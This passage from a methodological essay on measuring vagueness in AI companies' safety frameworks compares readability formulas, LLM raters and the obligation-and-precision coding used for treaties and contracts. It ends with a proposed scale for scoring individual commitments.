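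This share measures the strength of an obligation, so a rise is evidence of weakening, not of vagueness. Open conditions such as "where appropriate" are closer to vagueness. Two of the four commitments in the invented paragraph have one: sharing results "where appropriate", and delaying release if an officer "deems it necessary". These conditions need a separate count, because a combined count would hide which kind of change had occurred. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) likewise counted four kinds of hedge separately in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, a study of moral arguments by AI models.

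Two people should classify the commitments, with the same precautions as for counting details, and the published results should include:

1. the exact words and phrases counted, and how often the two people agreed
2. the number of commitments behind each percentage
3. every change of modal verb in commitments that appear in both versions, whether it makes the commitment stronger or weaker
4. commitments that the company added, deleted or moved
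5. the simple count for the whole document, to show how much the restriction matters.

The individual changes are more informative than the percentages. Suppose 50 commitments appear in both versions, and the number with a weak modal rises from five to eight. The share rises from 10% to 16% whether three commitments became weaker, or seven became weaker and four became stronger. With so few commitments, a researcher can print the old and new wording of each one that changed, so readers can judge whether a change from "will" to "may" affects a minor procedure or the decision to stop training.

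## Readability formulas and why they do not measure vagueness

Readability formulas estimate how much effort it takes to read a text. Accounting researchers have used them for decades, and free software computes the scores in seconds. Long sentences and heavy vocabulary can make a framework hard to follow, and a reader who struggles with one may suspect the company of being vague on purpose. Readability scores can't test that suspicion, because a reader can understand every word of a sentence and still not know what the company has promised.

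### The Fog index

The best-known formula in accounting research is the Fog index, which Robert Gunning developed:

Fog = 0.4 × (average number of words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables)

Researchers call words with three or more syllables "complex". The formula estimates how many years of formal education a reader needs to understand the text in one reading. On the usual scale, a score of 12 to 14 is ideal, 14 to 18 is difficult, and 18 or more is unreadable.

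For example, "Operationalisation of countermeasures necessitates interdepartmental authorisation" has six words, five of them complex, so its Fog index is 0.4 × (6 + 83.3), or 35.7. Flesch Reading Ease and Flesch–Kincaid, which are also common, combine sentence length with syllable counts too, so they share most of the Fog index's weaknesses.

### Annual reports and hidden bad news

In *Annual report readability, current earnings, and earnings persistence*, Li (2008) applied the Fog index to far more documents than earlier readability studies, which had rarely covered more than 100. A 2006 draft of the paper covers 55,719 annual reports filed between 1994 and 2004. Li removed the tables and scored the remaining text. The average report scored 19.4, which counts as unreadable, while editorials in the *Wall Street Journal* averaged 15.2.

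Li examined whether managers write obscurely when they have something to hide, a concern behind the plain-English rules the SEC adopted in 1998. Companies with lower earnings had higher Fog scores, but the difference was tiny. A company with earnings equal to 11% of its assets scored about 0.05 lower than one with no earnings.

Fog had a more substantial link with later profits. Among profitable companies, about 5 cents less of each extra dollar of profit carried over to the next year at the 75th percentile for Fog (a score of 20.2) than at the 25th (18.4). Li concluded that managers may use difficult language to hide that good results won't last. The pattern was stronger at companies with more unexercised stock options, where managers had more reason to delay bad news.

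Other results fit this explanation less well. If managers were hiding bad news, companies with lasting losses should also have written less readable reports, but Li found little evidence that they did. Fog scores had no clear link to later share prices, so it was unclear what managers gained from obscure writing. A simpler possibility is that bad news takes longer to explain, as Bloomfield (2008) argued in *Discussion of Annual report readability, current earnings, and earnings persistence*.

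Siano and Wysocki (2019), in *The Primacy of Numbers in Financial and Accounting Disclosures*, offer another explanation for the link between readability and current earnings. Most researchers delete numbers before scoring a text, but Siano and Wysocki counted them and found that passages with more numbers tended to use simpler words. This was true even of *Wall Street Journal* articles that were not mainly about company earnings, whose writers had no results of their own to hide. When Siano and Wysocki controlled for the share of numbers in management's discussion, most of the link between readability and earnings disappeared.

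Dyer and colleagues found that readability and specificity declined together in the 10-Ks they studied, which is the best argument for using readability as an indirect measure of specificity. But they measured the two separately because they thought no single attribute could capture everything that matters to readers. A researcher who wants to know whether a framework has lost its numbers can count them directly.

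### Familiar long words and uncertain sentences

Loughran and McDonald (2014) argued in *Measuring Readability in Financial Disclosures* that the Fog index works badly even on annual reports, because half of the formula is wrong for business writing and the other half is hard to compute.

The faulty half of the formula is its count of complex words. About 48,000 complex words appear in 10-Ks, but 52 of them account for more than a quarter of all complex-word occurrences. The most frequent are "financial", "company", "interest", "agreement" and "including", which investors would easily understand. Loughran and McDonald also found that more financial jargon was associated with less uncertainty about a company's value, the opposite of what the formula implies.

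Regular readers of safety frameworks are familiar with long words such as "capability", "evaluation", "mitigation" and "security". If a company replaces "red line" with "capability threshold" throughout its framework, the Fog score will probably rise, even though these readers will find the new term just as easy.

Loughran and McDonald accept that sentence length is a reasonable sign of how hard a text is to read, but say it is hard to measure accurately in financial documents. Bulleted lists cause the same problem in frameworks. If "We will:" introduces five bullet points of 12 words each, sentence length adds 24.8 to the passage's score when a program treats the list as one sentence, but only 5.6 when the researcher turns each bullet into a separate sentence beginning "We will".

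### File size and complicated companies

As an alternative, Loughran and McDonald proposed using the size of the file a company submits to the SEC. They defined readability as how effectively a report communicates information relevant to the company's value, and reasoned that investors have more trouble finding that information in a longer document. Companies with larger files had more volatile share prices after filing, bigger earnings surprises and more disagreement among analysts. File size predicted these outcomes better than the Fog index did.

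Larger files may reflect more complicated companies rather than less clear writing. A bank operating in 40 countries has more to explain than a chain of bakeries, and its profits may be harder to forecast, so file size could predict uncertainty even if the two companies wrote equally clearly. In 2014 Loughran and McDonald thought that company complexity did not fully explain their results, but *Measuring Firm Complexity* (Loughran and McDonald, 2023) treats file size as a measure of complexity, alongside a new measure based on words. For the new measure, they began with 374 words that suggest complexity, such as "lawsuit", "leases" and "swaps", and kept the 53 that best predicted audit fees, earnings surprises and share-price volatility.

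File size also has a technical problem. In *A plain English measure of financial reporting readability*, Bonsall, Leone and colleagues (2017) warn that much of the change in 10-K file sizes over time comes from web formatting, data tags and embedded PDFs rather than from the text. Loughran and McDonald now prefer the file size after removing such material, which is almost equivalent to a word count (the correlation is above 0.99).

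The size of a framework's PDF would be even less useful, since a few large images could take up more of the file than all the text. Loughran and McDonald would not expect file size to work well on other types of document, such as news articles and press releases. A word count isn't affected by images, but it still doesn't measure vagueness. A company that replaces "rigorous testing" with a page describing each test makes its framework longer and more precise.

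### Plain English and the Bog index

Bonsall and colleagues proposed a different replacement, the Bog index, which measures how closely a text follows the advice in plain-English guides. Its inputs include passive verbs and "hidden verbs", which are verbs turned into nouns, as in "make a decision" for "decide". A higher score means a less readable text.

Bonsall and colleagues tested the index in controlled experiments and checked how it responded to a regulation meant to make prospectuses easier to read, which is stronger validation than a correlation with share prices. There is also some evidence that clearer prospectuses affected professional readers. Bonsall and Miller's *Does Readability of Financial Disclosures Affect the Bond Market?* links the SEC's efforts to improve clarity with better credit ratings, less disagreement between rating agencies and lower borrowing costs.

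One part of plain English, the active voice, does help with commitments. "Access will be revoked within 24 hours" leaves open who will do it, while "We will revoke access within 24 hours" makes clear that the company is responsible. A fall in passive verbs could therefore reflect a gain in precision. But an editor can also change "Appropriate steps will be taken" to "We will take appropriate steps". The second sentence is better English, but readers still can't tell which steps would be appropriate.

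The Bog index is also a measure for long documents. *Bog data*, a page that publishes scores for 10-Ks, gives no score to a report with fewer than 3,000 words of usable text, but a researcher comparing two versions of a commitment may have only 20 words of each.

### Complexity that informs and complexity that obscures

Difficult language can mean that a manager is hiding something or that the subject is difficult. Efretuei and Hussainey, in *The Fog Index in Accounting Research*, reviewed 126 articles that used the Fog index and found that telling these two causes apart was the main challenge.

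Bushee, Gow and Taylor (2018), in *Linguistic Complexity in Firm Disclosures*, tried to separate language that obscures from language that is complicated because its subject is. They studied earnings conference calls, in which managers present their quarterly results and then answer analysts' questions. Managers have more freedom over their wording on calls than in SEC filings, where regulation shapes much of the text. The analysts' questions provide a benchmark, because analysts have little reason to obscure anything. If they use complicated language too, the subject is probably complicated.

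The method splits the complexity of the managers' language into an "information" component, which the analysts' language helps to predict, and an "obfuscation" component, which is the unexplained remainder. If the split is valid, the two should have opposite effects on information asymmetry, the gap between what better-informed and less-informed investors know. Bushee and colleagues found that more of the information component went with a smaller gap, and more of the obfuscation component with a larger one. *Linguistic Complexity in Firm Disclosures* (Arnold, 2018), a summary of the study, reports that obfuscation was associated with a decline of as much as 12% in how easily investors could trade the shares.

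This is good evidence that a raw Fog score mixes two things that a researcher should keep apart. Barth, Mansouri and Woebbeking (2025) likewise found that precise language on conference calls helps experts exchange information. Technical terms can do the same in a framework. Compare these two invented commitments about model weights:

- "We will keep the weights safe" has a Fog score of 2.4.
- "We will require multifactor authentication for access to the weights" has a score of 12.0.

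The second sentence is harder for most people to read, but a security auditor could check whether the company had complied.

The method would be difficult to apply to frameworks because they contain no questions from outsiders to use as a benchmark. Even with a benchmark, the method could only divide up complicated language, so it would miss the many vague promises that use simple words.

### A vague sentence with a better score

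Suppose a company's framework contains this commitment:

> We will pause training within 24 hours if the model scores above 50% on the test.

The sentence has 16 words and none of them is complex, so its Fog score is 0.4 × (16 + 0), or 6.4. The next version says:

> We may take steps we see fit.

This sentence has seven words, again none of them complex, so its Fog index is 0.4 × (7 + 0) = 2.8. The lower score correctly indicates that the sentence is easier to read, but the commitment is no clearer, because the company has removed the deadline, the threshold and the duty to pause.

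The vaguer sentence scores lower however a program handles the numbers. The first sentence scores 5.6 if the program deletes "24" and "50%", and 11.4 if it counts them as complex words because of how they sound when read aloud. A longer text wouldn't solve the problem, because a whole page of sentences like the second one would also score 2.8.

Researchers can't fix this by treating low scores as a sign of vagueness instead. The table shows how the score changes when a company revises a shorter commitment.

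| Wording | Effect on the commitment | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| We will pause training until safeguards are in place. | Original | 3.6 |
| We **may** pause training until safeguards are in place. | The company no longer has to pause | 3.6 |
| **Where appropriate,** we will pause training until safeguards are in place. | Vaguer, because the company decides when the promise applies | 8.0 |
| We will pause training until **protections** are in place. | Almost none | 8.0 |

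Changing "will" to "may" weakens the sentence most but leaves the score unchanged, because both words have one syllable. Adding "where appropriate" more than doubles the score, but so does replacing "safeguards" with a three-syllable synonym.

### What readability can show about a framework

Readability is still worth measuring for its own sake, and some laws set minimum scores for certain consumer documents. Employees have to follow a framework, and members of the public may want to know what a developer has promised about catastrophic risks. If the Fog score of a framework's main text rises from 14 to 19, fewer people will probably be able to read it, even if every commitment is as precise as before.

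The researcher should score both versions with the same program and check some of the results by hand. Li counted the words and syllables in a few paragraphs from each of ten reports, and the program's figures were usually within 5% of the hand counts. Li also found that Microsoft Word, at that time, never reported a Flesch–Kincaid grade above 12. Scoring one version of a difficult document in Word and the next in another program could therefore have made readability appear to fall sharply when it had not.

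Asking people questions about the text is a better test of whether they understand it. Consider this invented rule:

> We will stop training if the test fails or the board objects unless safeguards are in place.

Its Fog score is only 6.8, but two employees could read it differently. One might think the safeguards allow training to continue after a failed test or an objection from the board, while the other might think they matter only if the board objects. A researcher could give employees the rule and a short description of an incident, then ask what the company must do. Wrong answers would suggest the passage is hard to follow, while disagreement among careful readers would suggest the wording leaves the answer open.

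A very readable framework may also discourage people from checking other sources. The American Accounting Association (2017) describes research by Asay, Elliott and Rennekamp which suggests that investors rely more on outside information when a company's disclosures are hard to read. Investors may rely too much on disclosures that are easy to read. If readers of frameworks behave the same way, a short, easy document full of promises like "We may take steps we see fit" could receive less outside checking than a difficult one with firm deadlines.

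## Using language models to rate bloat and specificity

Whether "sufficient time" makes a promise vague depends on the meaning of the whole sentence, so word counts can't detect it. Large language models (LLMs) respond to context, and researchers have tried using them in two ways. One is to measure padding by how much shorter a model's summary is than the original document. The other is to give a model a definition of a property, such as specificity, and have it score the text. An LLM used to score or classify text is called an LLM rater. Different models often score the same text differently, so ratings from one model are weak evidence that a framework has become vaguer.

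### Measuring bloat with summaries

Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2023), in *Bloated Disclosures*, proposed this formula:

bloat = (words in the original − words in the summary) / words in the original

A 1,000-word document with a 250-word summary has a bloat of 0.75, because the summary is 75% shorter. Kim and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to summarise 1,790 management discussions and 8,537 earnings calls from US companies, covering 2009 to 2020. They instructed the model to use only the information in the text and set no limit on the length of the summaries. Average bloat was 0.75 for the management discussions and 0.69 for the calls.

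They reported that bloat was associated with less well-informed markets. When a management discussion's bloat score was one standard deviation higher, share prices were 12.2% more volatile after filing, and the estimated probability that a trade came from a better-informed investor was 0.8 points higher.

These findings can no longer be relied on. The authors withdrew the working paper on 9 October 2025, after one of them tried to reproduce its key results using the method described in the paper and could not. They did not specify in the notice which results failed or why. The notice was still posted in April 2026. In June, the University of Chicago's business school still had a page presenting *Bloated Disclosures* without mentioning the withdrawal.

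Anyone can still compute bloat, but it would be a poor measure of vagueness because summaries leave out details. For example, a language model might summarize the 21-word promise to give an outside laboratory at least 20 working days with each new model as "Outside experts will test new models before release". That removes 13 of the 21 words, for a bloat of 0.62. The same summary would fit the vaguer 19-word "sufficient time" version, which would have a lower bloat of 0.58.

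### Seven models with the same instructions

Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, tested how much direct ratings depend on the choice of model. They took 1,946 earnings calls from large US companies in 2024 and kept only the managers' answers to analysts' questions, about 3,900 words per call. Seven inexpensive models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba, scored every call on thirteen measures, including sentiment, uncertainty, the clarity of managers' answers and several aspects of company culture. Every model received the same definitions, scales and instructions, and had to give a confidence level and a short justification with each score.

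Boustanifar and Mansouri compared the models in pairs by rank correlation, which is 1 if two models put the calls in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.52. It was highest for sentiment, at 0.85, and lowest for the specificity ratio, at 0.23. The specificity ratio had the most explicit rule, which was to count specific items as Hope and colleagues did and divide by the number of words.

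The models got both parts of that calculation wrong. The median number of items ranged from 12 for OpenAI's model to 100 for Google's. Their word counts ranged from about a tenth of the true count to more than twice it, and DeepSeek's model estimated the total by dividing the character count by 4.5. When Boustanifar and Mansouri substituted the true word counts, the correlation rose to 0.47. Researchers who use an LLM rater should therefore use an ordinary program to count words and do the division.

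Boustanifar and Mansouri also split the variation in scores into three parts: one from the text, one from the model, and a remainder that includes random error. Suppose model A scores a clear passage 0.2 for vagueness and a vague one 0.6. If model B scores them 0.4 and 0.8, the gap between the passages is the same but both scores are higher, and the split attributes that increase to the model. If B instead scores them 0.8 and 0.4, the models disagree about which passage is vaguer, and that disagreement goes into the remainder. The split attributes a difference between passages to the text only if the models' scores share it.

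| Measure | Average rank correlation | Variation from the text | Variation from the model | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.85 | 74% | 10% | 16% |
| Uncertainty | 0.64 | 21% | 62% | 17% |
| Specificity (overall impression) | 0.54 | 42% | 15% | 43% |
| Management clarity | 0.53 | 26% | 29% | 45% |
| Integrity | 0.32 | 13% | 59% | 28% |
| Specificity ratio | 0.23 | 4% | 68% | 28% |
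| Average of all thirteen | 0.52 | 34% | 33% | 32% |

Management clarity is the closest of these to vagueness, because the prompt listed vague language and evasive answers as signs of low clarity. Only about a quarter of the variation in its scores came from the text. Models might agree more when rating a single commitment than when rating a long conversation, but that needs checking.

A model may fail to apply even a detailed definition. In a call in November 2024, managers of the retailer Best Buy discussed import tariffs. The prompt listed tariffs as an example of political risk, and OpenAI's model scored the call 0.75 because of that discussion. Alibaba's model scored it 0, although it also mentioned the tariffs in its justification.

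The models' confidence levels did not help identify reliable scores. About 30% of scores came with a confidence of exactly 0.80. Keeping only the scores where both models in a pair were at least as confident as usual lowered the average correlation between the models from 0.52 to 0.48, and stricter cut-offs lowered it to as little as 0.33.

Much of the disagreement between models seems to come from the models themselves rather than from vagueness or ambiguity in what managers said. Boustanifar and Mansouri checked whether the calls that models disagreed about also divided analysts and investors, and found no significant link with any of five outcomes, including the spread of analysts' forecasts and trading volume.

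### What averaging and newer models repair

Averaging several models cancels some of their differences. If T, M and R are the shares of variation from the text, the model and the remainder, and n is the number of models, then

reliability of rankings = T / (T + R/n)

reliability of levels = T / (T + M/n + R/n)

For management clarity, the reliability of rankings was 0.36 with one model, 0.63 with three and 0.80 with seven. The reliability of score levels was only 0.71 with seven models, because an average still depends on whether the chosen models tend to score high or low. Boustanifar and Mansouri used 0.80 as a demanding standard. The seven-model average met it for rankings on ten of the thirteen measures, but for levels on only five. For the specificity ratio, its reliability was 0.49 for rankings and 0.22 for levels.

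An average can therefore be more reliable for comparing the vagueness of two versions of a framework than for giving one version an absolute score, such as 0.6. Even the comparison is reliable only if the same models score both versions. If a researcher scores version 2 with one model and version 3 a year later with its successor, a difference in their scores may come from the change of model. Averaging also can't correct a mistake that all the models share.

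The seven models were already old by late 2026, so Boustanifar and Mansouri rescored 250 of the calls with newer ones from OpenAI and Google. Agreement between the two companies' models hardly changed for sentiment (0.91 to 0.92), but it rose from 0.68 to 0.73 for management clarity and from 0.37 to 0.61 for the specificity ratio. The newer models' specificity ratios were also closer to those from an ordinary counting program, so they had become more accurate as well as more alike. However, their word counts were still as low as half the true number. The test covered only two providers and three measures, so the other models may have improved by more or less.

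Boustanifar and Mansouri cite more encouraging evidence from Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer (2026), who found that a single model can closely match human coders. A researcher can find out whether this holds for a particular task only by having people do some of it.

### Substantive and boilerplate statements about AI

Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, used an LLM rater on 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 companies listed in the UK. A keyword search first found 24,189 passages that seemed to mention AI and kept the two paragraphs on either side of each. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then sorted the passages into types, such as statements about using AI, about its risks or about suppliers. It gave passages of these three types one of three ratings:

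| Rating | Definition | Example from Jaworski and Sutton |
|---|---|---|
| Boilerplate | Generic enough to appear in any report | "AI is a rapidly evolving technology that may impact our business" |
| Moderate | Identifies an area but gives no mechanism or countermeasure | "AI regulation may affect our compliance obligations" |
| Substantive | Describes a mechanism and gives concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets | A company sets aside £5 million to make three AI systems comply with the EU's AI Act by a stated date |

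Here, "boilerplate" means text that sounds generic to the model, whereas studies of shared phrases use the term for wording that companies have in common. The model doesn't check whether other companies use the same words.

In 2025, 41.2% of the reports mentioned AI as a risk, but only 4.3% received a substantive rating for what they wrote about it. Each report gets the most common rating among its risk passages, so a report with three boilerplate passages and two substantive ones counts as boilerplate. The share of reports with at least one substantive passage is therefore probably higher than 4.3%.

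To check the model's labels, Jaworski and Sutton compared them with one person's labels for 474 passages from 15 companies. They re-examined every disagreement and kept whichever labels they judged correct. Against the final labels, the model found 97% of the passages about risk, and 82% of its risk labels were correct. For passages about using AI, the figures were 97% and 57%. The model also labelled 40 passages as describing harm that AI had already caused. All 40 labels were wrong, so Jaworski and Sutton reviewed every harm label in the collection by hand.

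This check probably overstates the model's accuracy. Nobody re-examined passages where the person and the model made the same mistake, and a reviewer who knows the model's answer may lean towards it. The agreement figures also cover passage types and narrower categories, such as kinds of risk, rather than the three ratings, so they provide little support for the 4.3% figure.

The ratings would also need changing before anyone used them on frameworks. For example, the sentence "Last year we spent £5 million on access controls that stopped employees from copying model weights" could count as substantive because it describes a mechanism and a concrete control, but it contains no commitment.

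### A protocol for rating frameworks

Researchers can ask a model, just as they can ask informed readers, which actions would keep or break a commitment. For each case, the model answers "kept", "broken" or "cannot tell", and an ordinary program calculates the score:

vagueness rating = number of "cannot tell" answers / number of all answers

The promise of outside testing could be checked against three cases: no outside testing, three days with a consultancy, and 30 days with a university laboratory. The version with "at least 20 working days" should produce no "cannot tell" answers if the cases specify working days. The version with "sufficient time" should produce at least one, for the three days with a consultancy. Changing "will give" to "may give" should produce no "cannot tell" answers, since nothing could break the promise. The versions being compared need the same cases, including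 some that are hard to decide.

The work is manageable. With 60 commitments in two versions each, three cases, four models and five runs, the models would produce 7,200 answers, compared with the 177,086 scores that Boustanifar and Mansouri requested.

1. Fix the prompt before scoring. The researcher should test it on passages outside the final sample, then publish its exact wording along with the model versions and settings. Otherwise it would be easy to keep rewording the prompt, perhaps without meaning to, until the expected trend appeared.

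2. Remove the company's name and the date of the document. A model may have learned from news articles that a developer weakened its framework, and could rate the company's reputation instead of the passage. Boustanifar and Mansouri cite Glasserman and Lin (2023), who found that a model's prior knowledge of companies affects its sentiment scores. The replacements must not make the text vaguer. "By 1 January 2027" can become "by [a stated date]", and the name of a committee can become "[a named committee]". Some passages will still be recognisable, so the researcher should finish by asking each model to guess the company and version, and report how often it was right.

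3. Show the passages in random order, each in a new conversation, with old and new versions mixed together. If a model rated all the old passages first and its standards drifted along the way, the drift would look like a change in the frameworks. Each passage should come with any definitions and footnotes it depends on.

4. Use models from several providers and publish each one's results beside the average. This prevents one model's interpretation from deciding the answer. If two models find that a framework became vaguer and two find that it became clearer, an average close to zero would hide the disagreement.

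5. Repeat the calculation without the model made by the company under review. Removing the name may not be enough, because Claude might recognise Anthropic's policy from its training. It might then be lenient, or it might use what it knows about the policy to fill gaps that an ordinary reader couldn't. Suppose Claude rates Anthropic's passages 0.10 lower for vagueness than the other models do, but rates other developers' passages only 0.02 lower. The extra 0.08 would be a reason to leave Claude out of Anthropic's score. Models from Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba could provide a further check, since none of these companies has a framework in Zhu's collection, although as competitors they are not entirely neutral.

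6. Run every question several times. A model can answer the same question differently on different occasions, and Wang and Wang (2025), whom Boustanifar and Mansouri also cite, found that averaging repeated runs can make results more consistent. If a commitment's rating rises from 0.30 to 0.40 between versions, but ratings of the same wording range from 0.25 to 0.45, the rise may be chance. Five runs of one model still count as one rater, because they can all repeat the same misreading.

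7. Have two people answer the same questions for a random sample of passages, without seeing the models' answers. The sample should include passages on which the models agree, since they may all be wrong. The researcher should report how often the two people agree with each other and how often each model agrees with them, separately for old and new versions. A model that is too strict only with newer wording could create a trend by itself. If the models do much worse than the people, their ratings are suitable only for choosing which passages a person should read.

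## Coding obligation and precision as scholars of treaties and contracts do

Political scientists were training people to judge whether a treaty's text separates compliance from violation long before language models could be used for the task. Treaties and safety frameworks share a problem, in that the parties they bind often decide for themselves what the vaguer words require. Scholars of contract law have studied the related question of when a vague promise works better than a precise one.

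### Three dimensions of a rule

Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, describe how closely an international arrangement resembles law by rating it on obligation, precision and delegation. Delegation is the authority that the parties give outsiders to interpret and apply the rules.

| Dimension | High | In between | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation | An unconditional duty that the parties intend to be legally binding | Duties with escape clauses, then duties only to "endeavor" or "seek" | Recommendations, then an explicit statement that the text is not binding |
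| Precision | Only narrow questions of interpretation remain | Limited questions remain, then broad areas of discretion | Standards that mean something only in a specific situation, then rules so open that nobody can tell whether conduct complies |
| Delegation | Courts make binding decisions | Arbitrators or mediators give non-binding help | The parties bargain among themselves |

Drafters can vary obligation and precision independently. The Helsinki Final Act, a 1975 agreement on security in Europe, was explicitly non-binding but moderately precise. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer was legally binding but stated most of its commitments in general language. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol added detailed rules, so precision rose while obligation stayed high.

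The scheme deliberately leaves out how much a rule requires. Abbott and colleagues point out that a 55-mile-an-hour limit is more precise than "drive slowly" but may not slow anyone down. Drivers who normally do 50 and take "slowly" to mean 40 will go slower under the vague rule. Applying the scheme to AI safety frameworks therefore calls for a separate record of what each commitment requires.

### Coding precision in treaties

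Abbott and colleagues did not think their dimensions could be fully measured. Koremenos (2009), in *The Continent of International Law*, tried to measure them in a random sample from the United Nations Treaty Series, which contains more than 50,000 agreements. The sample covers economics, the environment, human rights and security. Coders gave each agreement one of four ratings, based on how easily one could tell whether a party was complying with the agreement's main provisions.

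| Rating | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Very precise | 1982 tax treaty between Italy and Australia | Defines the taxes and sets criteria for residency |
| Somewhat precise | 1983 agreement between Canada and Denmark on the marine environment | States what to do in an emergency, but makes some duties subject to each country's laws |
| Somewhat vague | 1975 convention on migrant workers | Gives a lot of direction, but also uses phrases such as "adopt all necessary measures" |
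| Very vague | 1948 Genocide Convention | Leaves unclear which groups it protects and whether states must intervene by force |

By 2012 the sample had grown to 234 agreements. Koremenos and Hong (2012) report in *Explaining Away the Human Rights Dummy* that 83% of them were somewhat or very precise. Only 2% of the economic agreements were on the vague side, compared with 39% of the human rights agreements.

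Koremenos and Hong suggest that human rights treaties are less precise because the problems they address don't require the parties to match each other exactly, so the imprecision isn't necessarily a sign that governments are insincere. Arms treaties need numbers because if two superpowers agreed only to "reduce ballistic weapons", the one that cut more could end up worse off than with no treaty. But if two countries ban child labour and one defines a child as under 18 and the other as under 15, both still prefer the treaty to none. When Koremenos and Hong controlled for this difference and for the number of parties, the gap for human rights shrank by more than half and was no longer statistically significant.

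Vague wording can also make agreement possible. The American Convention on Human Rights protects life "in general, from the moment of conception". Negotiators added "in general" because 12 of the 23 member states allowed abortion in some cases. Koremenos (2016), in *(Im)precision and reservations*, treats imprecision as a rational choice by governments that want to cooperate. The argument is plausible, but it relies on researchers inferring what problem each treaty was meant to solve, partly from the treaty itself. It also does little to justify vague wording in a framework that a company writes alone, with no other signatories to satisfy.

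Two coders, trained for at least nine months, coded each agreement independently. They disagreed on about 4% of the questions with fixed answers, but many of those questions were factual, such as whether a treaty has a withdrawal clause. A third coder reread every agreement for precision alone and changed 15% of the ratings, all but one of them by a single step. That 15% is a better guide to how hard precision is to code, but it may still understate the difficulty, because most agreements fall into two of the four categories and coders would often agree by chance.

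The method would have two problems if applied to frameworks. Koremenos excluded agreements too vague to provide any objective test of performance, so the sample probably understates how vague treaties are. The same rule would exclude a framework's vaguest commitments. Rating a whole document on four levels is also too coarse, because if one commitment out of 60 changes from "20 working days" to "sufficient time", the document's rating will almost certainly stay the same. The coders' question is still useful, but it should be answered for each commitment.

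### Pledges that governments write for themselves

Climate pledges under the Paris Agreement resemble frameworks more closely than treaties do, because each government decides what to promise and then faces outside review. *Commitment Ambiguity and Ambition in Climate Pledges* (Tørstad and Wiborg, 2023) cites a count in which 32 of the first pledges had absolute emissions targets, 78 had targets relative to "business as usual", 9 had intensity targets (emissions per unit of output, for example), and 35 only outlined policies and actions.

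A promise to cut emissions to 20% below business as usual contains a number, but its meaning depends on a forecast of what emissions would otherwise have been. A developer's promise to "halve the risk compared with an unprotected model" would have the same problem. A person who asked how to check the promise would quickly notice this, but a program that only counts numbers would not detect it.

Tørstad and Wiborg found that ambiguous pledges were less ambitious than precise ones, measuring ambition by the global temperature rise each pledge implied. They distinguish *structural uncertainty*, where a government doesn't know what it can deliver, from *strategic ambiguity*, where it obscures its pledge on purpose. They argue that ambiguous pledges are less ambitious because uncertain governments fear being seen to fail and so promise less. The pattern was stronger in democracies, where voters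 and courts can punish failure more.

Both kinds of ambiguity can produce the same sentence, so a coder should rate the wording without inferring the motive. The finding is also a reason to record how much a vague commitment demands, although AI developers may not behave like governments.

### The case for deliberate vagueness

Thomas (2025) defines a contract term as vague to the extent that someone has to supply its content when interpreting it rather than when drafting it. Vagueness is then partly a matter of timing, and it is sometimes better to supply the content later.

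Scott and Triantis (2006), in *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design*, explain the tradeoff between precise and vague contract terms. If a contract requires a widget weighing ten pounds, the parties have defined the standard in advance, and in a dispute the court only has to establish the weight. If it instead requires a widget "of merchantable quality", the court has to decide what counts as evidence of quality, which may or may not include weight. The vague term makes a lawsuit more expensive, but the parties pay for that only if a dispute arises, and they avoid the cost of planning for every possibility. The court can also take into account what happened after the contract was signed.

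Precise terms therefore suit matters that are unlikely to change, while standards such as "best efforts" suit matters where a fixed rule could turn out wrong. Testing AI models seems to call for a standard. A promise of 20 working days of testing would be too short if the next model needed 60 and wasteful if a new method needed only 3, whereas "sufficient time" would fit both cases.

Scott and Triantis argue that terms like "best efforts" are common in business contracts, and that court procedure and settlements keep the cost of enforcing them lower than economic theory assumes. They are replying to economists who object that courts can't observe effort. In one version of this objection, which they cite, a court would accept any effort above zero as "best efforts".

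Drafters can combine specific and general terms. The European Economic Community's founding treaty banned price-fixing by name and also banned agreements that distort competition, which left the European Court to deal with conduct nobody had foreseen. A developer could likewise promise "sufficient time, and never less than 20 working days".

### Whether the defence holds for a framework

The argument from uncertainty applies to frameworks at least as well as to contracts, but the argument that somebody can judge later mostly does not. Either side of a business contract can object to a term before signing and go to court afterwards. A framework has only one author, which also holds most of the evidence and usually decides whether its own testing was sufficient.

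Abbott and colleagues describe the same weakness in international law. Where courts are undeveloped or little used, the actors governed by a vague rule usually interpret it themselves. Koremenos found that less precise treaties were more likely to delegate disputes to a third party, which suggests that governments take some account of this problem. A developer that makes its framework vaguer without giving anyone else a say in how to interpret it leaves out the outside check that less precise treaties are more likely to include.

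SB 53 may eventually provide an outside judge, since it makes companies answerable for following their own frameworks. But a court that clarifies a promise may not gain much control over whether anyone keeps it. Rajamani argues that the International Court of Justice has strengthened the content, language and precision of states' duties to cut emissions under the Paris Agreement, while oversight still depends mainly on the states themselves. Judging after the fact is also less useful for catastrophic risks than for ordinary goods, because a ruling that testing was insufficient would do little good if the model had already caused a disaster.

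The defence is strongest when someone other than the company makes the decision. For example, "We will give the outside laboratory as much time as it requests" contains no number, but anyone who sees the request can check whether the company complied. The coding should therefore record who makes the decision.

### A scale for one commitment

The following scale adapts these ideas to a single commitment. The ladder of obligation runs from "must" down to "may":

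| Score | Obligation | Typical wording |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Duty | "must", "shall", "will", or a plain statement such as "we test every model" |
| 3 | Intention | "should", "plan to", "expect to" |
| 2 | Effort | "aim to", "seek to", "will use best efforts to" |
| 1 | Consideration | "will consider" |
| 0 | Permission | "may", "might", "could" |

The coder rates how firmly the text binds the company to the practice itself, so "we will consider testing" scores 1 even though it contains "will". Prohibitions such as "employees may not copy the weights" score 4. Researchers should report moves up and down the scale rather than averages, because the steps are not equal in size and the order of "plan to" and "aim to" is debatable.

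Precision has five elements:

- **Actor:** who has to act
- **Trigger:** when the commitment applies
- **Action:** what the actor has to do
- **Deadline:** by when
- **Consequence:** what the company will do about the result, or if the action doesn't happen.

An element gets 2 points if an outsider who knew the facts could tell whether the company had complied with it. It gets 1 if the outsider could settle the extreme cases but not the ones in the middle, and 0 if the company could defend almost any answer. The coder leaves out an element that the commitment doesn't need, such as a deadline in "We will never publish the weights of our models". Then

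precision = points / (2 × number of elements scored)

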